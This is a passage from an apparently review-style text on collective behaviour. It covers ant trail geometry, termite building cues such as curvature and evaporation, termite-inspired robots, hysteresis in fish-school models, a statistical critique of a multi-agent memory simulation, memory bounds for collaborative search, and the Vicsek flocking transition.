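Both angles are measured from a line perpendicular to the boundary. To see why this path is fastest, suppose the crossing point moves a tiny distance δ along the boundary. The trip gets longer by ν₁ sin θ₁ · δ on one side and shorter by ν₂ sin θ₂ · δ on the other. If the two amounts differ, moving the point one way or the other saves time, so they are equal at the best crossing point.

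Krishnan and Mahadevan simulated ground with a slowness of 1 on one side and 10 on the other. If a path reaches the boundary from the faster side at 60 degrees to the perpendicular, it continues at an angle θ₂ given by sin θ₂ = 0.866/10 = 0.087. This is about 5 degrees, so the path crosses the slow ground by nearly the shortest route. With the start and finish each one unit from the boundary, the bent path is 3.0 units long and takes 12.0 units of time. The straight line between the same points is 2.7 units long but takes 14.9 units of time.

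The trail's improvement depended on the ratio β/(ℓ₀D_θ), where ℓ₀ is the distance from start to target. Convergence was sharpest when this ratio was about 1. Agents that followed the trail more weakly wandered, and their scent never built up into a trail. When following was stronger, agents reinforced detours before corrections could remove them, as Argentine ants do when they keep marking a long branch after a shorter one opens. By the paper's scaling argument, agents follow trails reliably when the ratio is well above 1, so the agents that improve a trail most are not the ones that follow it most faithfully.

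Krishnan and Mahadevan describe the agents' rules as local. The rule for following the scent is local, since it uses only the scent where the agent stands, but the correction is harder to class that way. To calculate Γ, the program simulates a complete trip, then works backwards from the end, adding up the effect of the ground and the scent on the cost of the trip. The correction just after the start therefore depends on conditions all the way to the target.

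An ant might do the calculation on its way home. Each backward step needs only the conditions at one point, so an ant retracing its path could remember three numbers, two for its position and one for its heading, and update them as it walked. That would count as a local rule, because an agent may use what it remembers. But the ant would have to follow its outward path closely and sense how the slowness of the ground and the steepness of the scent gradient change from place to place. Krishnan and Mahadevan give no evidence that ants do this.

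They do cite experiments showing that real trails bend where the surface changes, including one that Jan Oettler and colleagues published in 2013. The agreement is in the shape of the trail, which other rules might also produce. Alfred Bruckstein proved in 1993 that if each ant heads towards the ant in front, their path approaches a straight line, without any calculation along the way.

### What termites respond to when they build

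Grassé coined the term "stigmergy" to describe how termites coordinate their building, but biologists still disagree about which traces guide them. He saw that workers repairing a nest dropped soil pellets more or less at random until one heap reached a critical size. Workers then added to that heap, and it grew into a pillar. In the classic explanation, workers mix a "cement pheromone" into the pellets, and its scent attracts other workers, who add more pellets to the heap. If there are too few builders, the scent fades between visits and no pillar forms. Deneubourg's 1977 model produced regularly spaced pillars from these assumptions.

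The weakness of this explanation is that nobody had identified the pheromone by 2018 (Calovi, Bardunias and colleagues, *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites*). Termites do recognise freshly deposited soil, but *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (Facchini, Rathery and colleagues, 2024) points out that a general colony smell could draw workers to a spot without prompting them to build. There is better evidence that a different chemical, which the queen gives off, helps workers place the walls of her chamber.

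When termites start building, digging may matter more than depositing soil. *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction* (2017) reports that workers of two *Macrotermes* species, tracked in experimental arenas, dug at a few sites, and where they dropped soil depended on where those sites were. The more termites were already digging at a site, the more likely others were to join them. The statistical analysis attributed this to the digging itself and not to a chemical that stimulates deposition. If so, early building depends partly on the presence of working nestmates, as well as on the traces they leave.

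Calovi and colleagues tested whether the shape of the ground affects where termites move soil. They 3D-printed a surface with hollows, bumps and flat areas, coated it with about two millimetres of nest soil and put 25 *Macrotermes michaelseni* workers on it for up to an hour. Across 28 trials, they mounted the surface horizontally, at 45 degrees or vertically, which changed the height and slope of each point but not its curvature. In all three positions, the termites moved the most soil in the hollows, and neither height nor slope had a consistent effect. The termites also tended to gather in hollows before digging began, but curvature was more strongly related to where they moved soil than to where they walked. The cameras recorded only that soil had moved, so the team could not measure digging and depositing separately.

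Facchini and colleagues gave *Coptotermes gestroi* termites loose pellets, which they could carry without digging. The sterile, pheromone-free pellets lay on a disk of moist clay with either two small pillars or a low wall in the middle. Termites picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mainly at the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the disk. A pillar's tip is both its highest and its most sharply curved part. The top of the wall was level but curved most at its two ends, where the termites concentrated their deposits in 7 of 11 experiments. This suggests that curvature matters more than height.

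The termites also built at the edge of the disk, which curvature does not easily explain because the edge was smoothed almost flat. Moist clay met dry plastic there, so water evaporated quickly. Sharply curved tips also lose water quickly, because the air around them dries out over a shorter distance. To map evaporation, the team soaked identical clay in sodium bicarbonate solution and left it without termites. Salt built up fastest on the pillars, the wall and the edge, where the termites had dropped their pellets.

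The researchers mapped evaporation but did not vary it while keeping the shape fixed, which would be a stronger test. Their results include a small, accidental version of that test, because the clay dried out too early in three of the pillar experiments. Termites built at the edge in only one of those three, compared with nine of the other thirteen. The difference is in the expected direction, but three experiments are too few to rely on.

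The two curvature studies appear to contradict each other, since Calovi's termites worked in hollows and Facchini's built on bumps. Facchini and colleagues think that Calovi's team mostly measured digging. Their termites also dug in hollows, at the foot of the wall, and tended to start above the holes that supplied the clay with water. Both sets of results would make sense if termites dig where soil is wettest and build where it dries fastest. However, the studies used different species, and nobody has checked this explanation by counting digs and deposits separately on Calovi's surface.

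Moisture could also explain when *Macrotermes* termites extend a mound and when they seal it. Paul Bardunias and others proposed in 2020 that humid air forms a bubble at the open end of a tunnel and that workers drop wet soil at the bubble's edge. In still air, the new soil moves the bubble outwards and the tunnel grows. Wind pushes the edge back to the opening, and the termites close the tunnel. *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* (Carey, Bardunias and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea with a robot that dripped water as it moved. When humidity fell below 75%, the robot placed a foam block against an existing wall or block. It extended a short tunnel in still air, but closed the tunnel when a fan was blowing or its water tank was empty.

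*M. michaelseni* termites follow the same pattern, expanding their mounds mostly on still nights during or soon after the rainy season. The robot shows that humidity alone can produce this behaviour, although the experimenters had to supply the blocks and extend the tunnel's lid by hand. Termites may respond to something else that wind changes, such as carbon dioxide or air movement.

Moisture is now the best-supported cue for where termites place their first pellets. Facchini's experiments show that at least one species can start building without a cement pheromone, but they do not rule out a pheromone later in construction. A freshly dropped pellet is wet, so on a drying wall it could attract more pellets just as a scented one would, and Facchini and colleagues concede that the two effects would be very hard to tell apart. Simulations do not help much in separating them. *A growth model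 driven by curvature reproduces geometric features* models nest growth as depending on surface curvature, which could stand in for either moisture or a pheromone.

### Robots that build to order

Engineers can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the rules themselves. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes climbing robots that build a structure from square foam bricks. Each robot senses only the bricks and robots nearby. A user chooses the structure, and a program called a compiler turns it into a map. The map gives the final height of every stack of bricks and a one-way direction of travel between neighbouring stacks. Every robot carries a copy of the map and works out its position by counting steps from a marked first brick.

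A robot with a brick follows the arrows. It may add the brick to the stack it is standing on if that stack is unfinished, every stack with an arrow leading into it is taller or already finished, and every stack its own arrows lead to is the same height as it. The same-height rule doesn't apply where the two finished heights will differ too much for a robot to cross. The robot then steps forward and puts the brick on the stack it has just left. These rules are needed because a robot can only place a brick at its own level and climb one brick at a time. If the stack ahead were already taller, the robot would be too high to place its brick after stepping onto it.

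Werfel and colleagues proved that robots following these rules never block their own access or reach a point where they cannot continue. Any number of robots, working in any order, will therefore finish the structure if the compiler can find a map and the robots place their bricks correctly. In the demonstrations, people helped the three robots only by restocking the bricks.

Finding the map can be difficult. In *Compiler for Scalable Construction by the TERMES Robot Collective*, Deng, Hua and colleagues (2020) developed a faster compiler that handles up to a million bricks in about a minute. Some structures have no valid map even though a robot could physically build each part, and changing a single location can determine whether a valid map exists. The only known general way to tell whether a structure is buildable is to run the compiler. Deng and colleagues also found that changing how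 often robots take each permitted path could make construction about a hundred times faster.

Werfel's robots coordinate through stigmergy, but Camazine's definition of self-organisation would exclude them because they consult a map of the finished structure. Werfel's team also gave the robots rules without a fixed design, and the robots built a different network of branching paths each time. This is closer to what termites do, since no termite is known to carry a plan of the mound.

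The compiler derives the robots' instructions from the structure they are meant to build. Termite researchers instead have to infer the rules from the insects' behaviour and mounds. The proof for the robots does not help with this, because it concerns machines that detect neither scent nor moisture.

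## Memory in the agents and in the group

A half-built termite mound preserves the results of earlier work, so the termites that continue it don't need to remember that work. A group can store its past in the memories of individual agents as well as in their surroundings, as when ants learn the landmarks along a route. The positions and headings of the group's members can also preserve the effects of what it did before.

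Experimenters can find out which of these stores guides a group by altering one and leaving the others unchanged. *Combining social and private information* (Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch, 2026) describes such an experiment by Harrison and colleagues on the giant tropical ant *Paraponera clavata*. A Y-shaped maze on the ants' trail had sugar at the end of one branch and water at the end of the other, and ants returning from the sugar left scent on the paper on the floor. The experimenters then moved the scented paper to the other branch. Most inexperienced ants followed the scent, while most experienced ants took the branch where they had found food before.

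How much ants rely on memory or scent also depends on how reliable each is. In another experiment in the same review, more ants followed the scent against their own memory when dim light made landmarks harder to see. Memory can lead ants to disregard a scent trail, but perhaps cannot turn the trail into a signal to stay away. Black garden ants that were punished on the scented branch of a maze learned to ignore the scent, choosing that branch about half the time, but did not learn to avoid it, although they did learn to avoid a different odour.

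Deneubourg's formula for the two-branch bridge leaves out individual memory. This omission is safer for ants exploring a new bridge than for ants that have used the same trail for weeks.

### A school that depends on its past

*Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2002) showed that a group can depend on its history even if its members remember nothing. They simulated schools of 100 fish. Each fish turns away from any neighbour within a distance of 1. If no neighbour is that close, it aligns with those out to a distance r_o and steers towards those between r_o and 14, weighting the two equally. Each fish cannot see directly behind itself, can turn by at most 40 degrees per second, and makes small random errors in its heading.

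Two order parameters describe the school:

p = |Σ vᵢ| / N

m = |Σ rᵢ × vᵢ| / N

N is the number of fish, vᵢ is the heading of fish i, and rᵢ is the direction from the school's centre to that fish. The polarisation p is close to 1 when all the fish swim the same way. The rotation m is high when they mill, or circle an empty centre.

Couzin's team slowly widened the alignment zone and then narrowed it, running 2,000 steps at each value of r_o and repeating the procedure 15 times. As the zone widened, a disordered swarm began to mill at an r_o of about 1.5 and changed to parallel motion beyond about 2.5. As the zone narrowed, the school stayed parallel until r_o fell below about 1.5, then broke up into a swarm without milling. Between 1.5 and 2.5, the same rules can give either milling or parallel motion, depending on what the school was doing before. Physicists call this dependence on history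 *hysteresis*.

Each simulated fish responds only to the current positions and headings of its neighbours, but these result from the group's past movements. In a parallel school, a fish's neighbours already share its heading, so aligning with them keeps the school parallel. In a mill, the fish ahead are always turning slightly, so following them keeps the group circling. If every fish were replaced with a new one in the same position and with the same heading, the group would carry on as before.

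Researchers disagree about whether such a memory could last indefinitely. Paley, Leonard and colleagues (2007), in *Spatial Models of Bistability in Biological Collectives*, analysed a simpler model mathematically and found that circular and parallel motion can both be stable under the same rules if the distance over which agents align is smaller than the circle they swim in. Chan and Kanso (2026), in *Noise-induced collective memory in schooling fish*, reached a different conclusion after running 300 simulations of Couzin's model from random starts at each width of the alignment zone. At most widths, all 300 ended in the same state. Some schools milled while others swam in parallel only when the width was close to 3.1 body lengths.

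Chan and Kanso propose that only one of the two states is stable at any given width, and that schools linger in the other because the pull away from it is weak near the changeover. They represent this with the equation

dP = rP(1 − P) dt + σ dW

P is the polarisation, which is 0 for milling and 1 for parallel motion. r is how far the alignment zone exceeds the changeover width, and σ dW is a random push. The first term moves P towards 1 when r is positive and towards 0 when r is negative, and it almost vanishes near r = 0.

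They also repeated the widening and narrowing at different noise levels. History mattered most at 0.05, a level similar to Couzin's. At 0.10, the fish never milled and history made almost no difference. At 0.01, schools that had become parallel never returned to milling, even at widths where every random start had led to a mill.

The result at the lowest noise level fits two stable states at least as well as it fits the equation. If parallel motion were unstable at those widths, noise would only need to start the school drifting away, so cutting the noise to a fifth would delay the change only slightly. The same cut could delay the change enormously if parallel motion were stable, because noise would then have to push the school over a barrier. Chan and Kanso chose their equation because it behaves like the simulated schools, rather than deriving it from the fish's rules, so it does not settle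 whether parallel motion is stable at those widths.

Real schools also switch between these states. For *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish* (2013), Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues filmed groups of 30 to 300 golden shiners, a small freshwater fish, in a shallow tank. When a school switched between milling and parallel motion, the fish's speed, spacing and local alignment hardly changed, which suggests that the same individual behaviour can support both. Larger groups held their arrangement for longer. The longest mill lasted 17 seconds among 30 fish and nearly 21 minutes among 300. But contact with the walls triggered some of the switches, and the team did not vary how strongly the fish aligned, so this is not a direct test of Couzin's result.

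Hysteresis in a group can come from memory held in the agents or in their arrangement. In Beuria's *Non-Markovian Collective Motion from Self-Regulated Perceptual Dynamics* (2026), each simulated agent has a slowly changing internal variable. Recent alignment with neighbours raises this variable, which makes the agent align more readily in future. When Beuria raised the strength of this feedback and then lowered it, the group's order followed a different path on the way down than on the way up, much as in Couzin's schools, although here the agents themselves carry a memory. The gap between the paths depended partly on how the sweep was done. Scrambling the agents' positions and headings would help separate the two explanations, because it would erase a memory held in the arrangement but leave the internal variables intact.

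### Memory against traces in a simulation

Khushiyant (2025), in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested how much memory and traces each contribute when agents can both remember and leave traces. Seven simulated agents foraged for 100 steps on a 15-by-15 grid. The agents could remember up to 50 items about food, danger, other agents and explored ground, and could leave traces of the same four types.

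The strength of a memory is multiplied by a fixed factor at each step. For food the factor is 0.985, which gives a half-life of about 46 steps. Memories of danger have a half-life of about 346 steps, so they barely fade during a run, while memories of other agents have a half-life of about 14 steps. Khushiyant chose these rates to reflect how quickly each kind of information goes out of date.

The main comparison used 50 runs of each design:

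| Design | Mean score | Standard deviation | Food per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and traces | 1654 | 321 | 110 |
| Memory alone | 1564 | 336 | 104 |
| Random movement | 1117 | 261 | 74 |
| Neither memory nor traces | 927 | 256 | 62 |
| Traces alone | 910 | 226 | 61 |

Khushiyant concludes that agents benefit from memory alone but need it to interpret traces. Agents with only memory scored 69% more than agents with neither memory nor traces, but only 40% more than agents that moved at random.

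Oddly, random movement did better than two of the designs. Khushiyant suggests that agents without memory follow outdated traces, but the agents with neither memory nor traces did about as badly. The more likely cause is the rule both designs use for choosing where to move.

Traces alone may also have failed partly because of how the model was designed. In the published equations, a trace affects an agent by multiplying the strength of a memory the agent already has, so it has no effect on an agent without memories. Argentine ants, by contrast, turn directly towards the stronger scent.

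Nor does the experiment establish that traces help agents that already have memory. The two designs differ by 90 points. With 50 runs each, the standard error of that difference is

√(321²/50 + 336²/50) ≈ 66

so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. If traces made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 40 points to a gain of about 220, so a useful benefit is possible but unproven.

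The score combines exploration, food and coordination with weights of 1, 15 and 5, but almost all of it comes from food. With memory alone, the agents collect 104.185 units of food, which contribute 1562.8 of the 1563.9 points. Exploration and coordination together add little more than one point to any design's score, so the table effectively compares food collection.

Khushiyant's second claim, based on further simulations with up to 625 agents, is that traces work better than memory above about 0.20 agents per cell. With 500 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, the design with traces alone scored 105 and the one with memory scored 75. Yet the agents with memory collected more food, 28.7 units each against 24.8. They collected more at every density tested. On the small grid, their advantage shrank from 80% at the lowest density to 14% at the highest, and on the larger grids it was between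 15% and 22%.

The claimed advantage of traces therefore comes entirely from the composite score, which Khushiyant must have calculated differently this time. Fifteen times 28.7 is 431, far more than the reported 75, and the paper gives no second formula. Coordination may have had more influence on the new score. By Khushiyant's definition, agents reach a consensus on a cell once two of them have left the same type of trace there. Crowding makes this more common whether or not it helps the agents find food.

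In the low-density simulations, the agents with memory had traces as well, so the comparison was between traces alone and traces plus memory. The same seems to be true at high density. If so, a better score for traces alone would mean that adding memory made the agents worse by that measure.

### A predicted threshold of 0.230

Khushiyant presents the change at high density as confirmation of a phase transition, an abrupt change in the state of a system, at a predicted 0.230 agents per cell. The prediction comes from a mean-field approximation with two equations:

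dM/dt = αcT − M

dT/dt = ρM − μT

M is the average amount of memory and T is the average amount of trace. Agents turn traces into memories at a rate α, and traces disappear at a rate μ. Each agent interacts with c others on average, and there are ρ agents per cell. Time is measured in units that make memory decay at a rate of 1.

Memories lead agents to leave traces, which in turn create memories. When the amount of trace is steady, T = ρM/μ. Putting this into the first equation shows that memory grows if αcρ/μ is greater than 1, which gives a threshold of

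ρ_c = μ / (αc)

Khushiyant estimates μ at 0.20, α at 0.025 and c at 3.5. The threshold should then be 0.20/(0.025 × 3.5) = 2.29 agents per cell. The paper gives 0.229, rounded to 0.23, which is too low by a factor of ten. The highest density in the simulations was 0.30, so none came near the threshold of 2.29.

Khushiyant reports that the simulations confirm the predicted crossover density of 0.230 to within 13%, but the simulations on the larger grids did not locate a crossover. Traces were already well ahead at 0.20, the lowest density with a composite score on those grids, and the 13% is the difference between that density and the prediction. On the small grid, the two scores at the highest density were effectively tied, at 24.84 and 24.79 with standard deviations of about 1.

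Even a clear crossover would not be evidence for a phase transition, because the scores of two designs can cross while each changes gradually with density. The equations instead concern whether memories and traces can sustain each other within one design. To test them, Khushiyant would need to measure an order parameter, such as the share of movements guided by shared traces, at many densities and check whether it changes more sharply on larger grids. The paper's plot of this quantity shows only the theoretical curve.

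### How little memory an efficient search needs

A proof can set a minimum memory requirement for every possible design, including those that no simulation has tested. Feinerman and Korman (2012), in *Memory Lower Bounds for Randomized Collaborative Search and Applications to Biology*, proved the first such minimum for groups that search partly at random. Their fuller treatment, *The ANTS Problem* (2017), gives matching upper and lower limits.

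In their problem, k agents leave a nest on an infinite square grid to look for a treasure at an unknown distance D. They can share information in the nest but cannot communicate after they leave. Desert ants also seldom communicate outside the nest. The search takes at least about D + D²/k steps. An agent needs D steps to reach the treasure, and roughly 2D² cells lie within that distance, so even if the agents divide the work perfectly, each has about 2D²/k cells to check. Ignoring constant factors, 100 agents need about 200 steps to find a treasure 100 cells away, and a single agent needs about 10,000.

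Agents that know k can come within a constant factor of this limit. Each walks to a random point within some radius of the nest, searches outwards in a spiral, returns, and tries again, with the radius growing over time. The length of the spiral is proportional to the area within the radius divided by k, so the agents together search a sizeable share of that area in each round. Their spirals are too short and leave gaps if they overestimate k, and they waste time searching the same ground if they underestimate it.

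A rough estimate of the group's size is enough, such as the nearest power of two. There are only about 20 powers of two up to a million, so an agent in a group of a million needs 5 bits to store the estimate, compared with 20 for the exact number. In general, the estimate for a group of k agents takes about log log k bits, with logarithms to base 2.

Feinerman and Korman proved that any method needs at least this much memory, to within a constant number of bits. Suppose all the agents start in the same state, know nothing about k, and still search almost as fast as possible. If k is small compared with T, a group of k agents must cover much of the area out to a distance of about √(Tk) within T steps, because that is where D²/k equals T. This area contains about Tk cells, so each agent must visit about T of them on average. About half of the area lies in an outer ring that a group half as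 large would not have to reach in that time.

An agent that does not know k must behave the same way whatever the group's size. It must therefore visit about T cells in each of the rings for 2 agents, 4 agents, 8 agents, and so on. The rings do not overlap, and there are about log k of them, so the agent would need about T log k steps but has only T. Without information about k, the search must be slower than the limit by a factor of slightly more than log k.

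Memory lets agents specialise. An agent with b bits of memory can start in any of 2ᵇ states, and agents in different states can concentrate on different rings. An agent in any one state can deal with only a few rings, so the group needs about log k states, or log log k bits.

The theorem covers only what an agent knows when it leaves the nest, not the memory it uses to walk a spiral or find its way home. It also applies only to searches close to the fastest possible, as *Trade-offs between Selection Complexity and Performance when Searching the Plane without Communication* (2014) points out. For 10,000 ants, log log k is about 3.7 bits, but the bound is log log k minus an unspecified constant, so it does not yet give a figure for a real colony. Feinerman and Korman hoped that biologists would measure how fast real ants search. If the ants were close enough to the fastest possible search,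 the theorem would show that they leave the nest with some information about the size of their group.

Marks left in the environment can replace this information. In *Optimal and Resilient Pheromone Utilization in Ant Foraging*, Afek, Kecher and Sulamy (2015) gave simulated ants a fixed number of internal states, too few to count distances, but let them leave permanent marks. An ant first adds one cell to each of three lines of marks running east, south and west from the nest. It then follows a fourth line north to the first unmarked cell and marks it. This mark reserves the next layer, a diamond of cells all at the same distance from the nest. The ant zigzags round the layer, changing direction whenever it meets a marked line, and then returns to the nest. Later ants find the mark and move on to the next layer.

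The group finds the treasure within a constant factor of D + D²/k steps, using a number of marks proportional to D, and no ant needs to know k. Without marks, these ants would fail, because a finite number of them can't cover an endless grid. An ant with S states that crosses more than S unmarked layers must enter some state twice. Since its surroundings haven't changed and it makes no random choices, it then repeats the same movements forever.

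Even a one-bit mark can determine whether a search is possible. *Online Treasure Hunt in Vertex-Permuted Dynamic Rings* (2026) studies a search on a ring of places whose order changes over time. A single agent that makes no random choices can be sure of finding the treasure only if it can flag the places it visits and see flags on neighbouring ones. An agent that makes random choices can find the treasure without flags.

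Afek's ants also show that Khushiyant's conclusion about traces does not always hold. The ants store no locations and have only a few internal states, but they use traces well because their rules specify what to do at each mark. But their marks never fade. If the marks evaporated like real pheromone, an ant might mistake a gap in the northern line for the end of the line and search a layer that another ant had already covered.

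## How copying neighbours produces a common direction

Each member of a flock can see which way its neighbours are heading, so the flock can agree on a direction without leaving marks or remembering a route. Craig Reynolds's simulated birds of 1987, which he called boids, followed three rules. Each bird moved away from neighbours that were too close (separation), matched the movement of those around it (alignment) and steered towards them to avoid drifting off (cohesion). Couzin's simulated fish obey a version of the same rules. Reynolds chose his rules to reproduce the look of a flock (de Lamo, Miguel and Pastor-Satorras, *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion*, 2026). Because all three act at once, it is hard to tell what each contributes.

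### The Vicsek model

Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues kept only alignment in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995). Their agents are points that all move at the same constant speed v in a square of side L. An agent that leaves by one edge comes back in at the opposite one. At each time step, every agent moves and turns:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t)

θᵢ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

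Here xᵢ is the position of agent i, θᵢ is its heading, and vᵢ is a step of length v in that direction. ⟨θ⟩ᵣ is the average heading of all agents within distance r of agent i, including agent i itself, and r is the unit of length. Δθ is a random error, equally likely to take any value between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the strength of the noise. At η = 2π, agents turn completely at random.

Suppose an agent heads at 10° and has three neighbours heading at 20°, 60° and 350°. Averaging the four numbers would give 110°, a direction in which none of them is going. The model instead adds up the headings as arrows. Their cosines sum to 3.41 and their sines to 1.21, and the angle whose tangent is 1.21/3.41 is 19.5°. If the random error is −12°, the agent's new heading is 7.5°. Meanwhile it has taken one step along its old heading of 10°. (Most later versions use the new heading for the step.)

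As with Couzin's schools, the order parameter is the polarisation p, which is the length of the average of all the heading arrows. It is 0.90 for the four agents in the example and about 0.01 for 10,000 agents with random headings.

Vicsek and his colleagues started their agents at random positions with random headings. When agents were few and the noise was weak, they formed small groups that moved in different directions. When agents were dense and the noise was weak, almost all of them ended up moving in the same direction, which the rules had not specified. At a density of 0.4 agents per unit area, a common direction emerged only when the noise was below about η = 2.9, which allows errors of up to 83 degrees to either side.

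### Why the agents agree, and why they have to move

Alignment is a positive feedback. If slightly more agents happen to head north than south, the average heading around each agent leans north, so more of them turn north. Noise scatters the headings again. In a mean-field approximation of a version in which agents turn gradually, a small polarisation changes at the rate

dp/dt = (½ − D) p

where D is the strength of the noise and the ½ comes from alignment. A slight majority grows if D is below ½ and dies out if D is above it.

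Density does not appear in this equation because it assumes that every agent responds to the whole group. In the full model, an agent can copy only neighbours within range. If agents are scattered at random with a density of 0.1, about 73% have no neighbour within range, and these wander. At a density of 1, only 4% are alone. Having more neighbours also makes their average direction more reliable. If each neighbour is off course by about 30 degrees, independently of the others, the average of four is off by about 15 degrees and the average of sixteen by 7 or 8. Denser groups can therefore stay ordered under stronger noise, up to the mean-field limit of ½.

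If the agents stood still and only turned, they would be much like the XY model, which physicists use to describe a sheet of small magnets. *Exact results for active particle models* (2025) explains that, by the Mermin–Wagner theorem, the magnets in an infinitely large sheet cannot share a common direction if each responds only to those nearby. Neighbouring magnets point almost the same way, but the small differences add up, so magnets far enough apart point in unrelated directions, however weak the noise is.

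John Toner and Yuhai Tu argued in 1995 that motion removes this limit. An agent that is slightly off course drifts sideways and meets new neighbours, so information about direction is carried by moving agents as well as passed between neighbours. *Flocks, herds, and schools* describes a sort of "negative feedback" in which errors in heading improve this transport, which then suppresses the errors. The theorem still holds, because it concerns systems in equilibrium, and agents that keep propelling themselves are not in equilibrium.

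### Gradual or sudden

Vicsek's team concluded that order appears gradually, without a jump. They found that as the noise η falls below its threshold η_c, p rises from zero roughly in proportion to (η_c − η)^0.45. Larger groups followed this formula over a wider range of noise, and the largest had 10,000 agents. The team wrote that "only an extremely unusual crossover could change this tendency".

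Grégoire and Chaté reported just such a crossover in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* (2004). At a density of one agent per eight units of area, they simulated a box 512 units wide, which holds about 33,000 agents. Near the threshold, the group was either ordered or disordered and spent little time in between. To detect this, they used a quantity called the Binder cumulant,

G = 1 − ⟨p⁴⟩ / (3⟨p²⟩²)

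where the angle brackets are averages over time. G is about 2/3 in a steadily ordered group and 1/3 in a disordered one. If a group is ordered for a fifth of the time and has almost no order for the rest, G is 1 − 1/(3 × 0.2), or −0.67. A sharp dip below zero therefore suggests that the group is switching between two states, and the dip appeared only in large boxes.

Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues (2007), in *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion*, found that the jump emerges in boxes about 128 units wide when the density is 2 and agents move half a unit per step. Horton and Holubec (2025), in *Order-Disorder Transition and Phase Separation in Delay Vicsek Model*, note that the width needed is inversely proportional to the agents' speed. Vicsek's agents moved only 0.03 units per step, so at a density of 2 the box would have to be about 2,100 units wide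 and hold some nine million agents.

This partly explains why the dispute lasted. *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025), a review, still describes the change as gradual in the limit of zero speed. In a box of fixed size, the change is indeed gradual if the agents are slow enough, but at any fixed speed it is sudden if the group is large enough. *Collective motion* (2010), a review that Vicsek co-wrote, reports Chaté's evidence for the sudden change in large groups.

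Large groups behave differently because they have room for dense bands of aligned agents. Agents in a dense patch have more neighbours and align more easily. The patch then moves as a unit, sweeps up scattered agents, and grows into a band that travels through a thin, disordered "gas" of agents. If more agents are added at the same noise, the density of the gas stays the same and more bands form, until an evenly spread, ordered flock replaces the bands and gas. A small box cannot hold a band, so its agents become ordered everywhere at once.

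The change is therefore more like vapour condensing into droplets than a magnet gaining strength. Order jumps locally, between the gas and the bands, but Horton and Holubec point out that the average order would not jump in an unlimited area, because the bands could begin by covering a tiny share of it.

The most detailed map of these states is in *Phase Diagram of the Two-Dimensional Vicsek Model* (Duan, Chaté and colleagues, 2026), whose largest simulations had over 400 million agents. The map divides the region with bands into two parts. In one, bands travel through the gas, and in the other, crossing bands share the space with large areas of ordered flock.

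They also found that a patch of agents moving against the flow can destroy a flock's common direction when noise is fairly strong. They placed such a patch, 32 units by 5, in an ordered flock, and it grew at a constant speed until the common direction was lost. At weaker noise the patch died out. *How Continuous Symmetry Stabilizes the Ordered Phase of Polar Flocks* (2026) attributes the flock's survival at weaker noise to the agents' freedom to turn to any angle, which makes the front of a growing patch unstable. Flocks restricted to a few fixed directions lack this protection.

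Bands can be fragile too. In a companion paper, *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model*, Duan and colleagues destroyed regular patterns of bands in the same way. They do not know whether this is possible throughout the region with bands. If it is, a large enough group there would never settle on a common direction, and its bands would keep colliding and re-forming.

### Where the error enters

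In Vicsek's model, an agent works out the average heading perfectly and then makes a mistake in turning. Grégoire and Chaté also tried putting the mistake into what the agent perceives:

θᵢ(t+1) = direction of [Σ eⱼ + η nᵢ u]

Here eⱼ is an arrow of length 1 along the heading of neighbour j, nᵢ is the number of neighbours, and u is an arrow of length 1 in a random direction. Physicists call this kind of noise *vectorial* or *extrinsic*, and they call an error in turning *angular* or *intrinsic* noise.

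Errors in turning and errors in perception affect order differently. On the scale that later papers use, where 1 is completely random, a turning error of strength 0.4 can put an agent off by up to 72 degrees whatever its neighbours do. The effect of a perception error of strength 0.6 depends on how closely the neighbours agree. If they all agree, their arrows add up to a length of nᵢ, and a random arrow of length 0.6nᵢ can deflect the result by at most 37 degrees. If they agree only partly and their arrows add up to 0.5nᵢ, the random arrow is longer and can send the agent in any direction. Perception errors therefore have less effect as order increases, which adds to the positive feedback and makes a jump easier to see.

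Cai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Physical Mechanisms Underlying the Emergence of Collective Order*, compared the two kinds of noise, errors in turning at a strength of 0.4 and errors in perception at 0.6, while raising the density. Their agents moved half a unit per step in a box 100 units wide. They let each group settle for 100,000 steps, measured it over the next 100,000 and averaged ten runs. With errors in turning, order rose smoothly from a density of about 1.25, or 12,500 agents, whereas with errors in perception it jumped at about 0.75, or 7,500 agents.

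The experiment shows that the two kinds of noise look different in groups of this size. This matters for real animals because few flocks or schools are much larger. We cannot rank the two densities, because turning noise of strength 0.4 and perception noise of strength 0.6 are not on a common scale.

The simulation also cannot establish that order appears gradually when the errors are in turning. Its box is smaller than the 128 units at which Chaté's team began to see a jump with the same speed and type of noise, though at a density of 2. Chaté and colleagues had already attributed the apparent difference between the two types of noise to small boxes. Cai's snapshots also suggest this, since they show bands under both types. To settle the matter, Cai's team would have to repeat the runs in larger and larger boxes and see whether the smooth rise steepens into a jump. All their runs began with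 random headings, so they would also need to start some from an ordered group, to see whether it stays ordered at densities where a random start stays disordered.

*Generalized particle systems* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar test. Its largest group had 4,096 agents, and it states that data from groups up to that size cannot distinguish a gradual transition from a sudden one.

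Cai and colleagues also calculated how fast their simulated groups produce entropy, a measure of how far a group is from equilibrium. The rate rose steeply where order appeared and peaked where there were bands, and they call entropy production the thermodynamic origin of the order. But they computed it from the movements of the same agents and did not vary it separately, so it is better evidence of where the transition occurs than of what causes it.

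Other kinds of noise can make the sudden change visible in smaller simulations. In *Self-Propelled Collective Motion with Multiplicative Scalar Noise* (2024), the error depends on how many neighbours an agent has, and a box 128 units wide was enough to show the change even when agents were slow and sparse.

### Who counts as a neighbour

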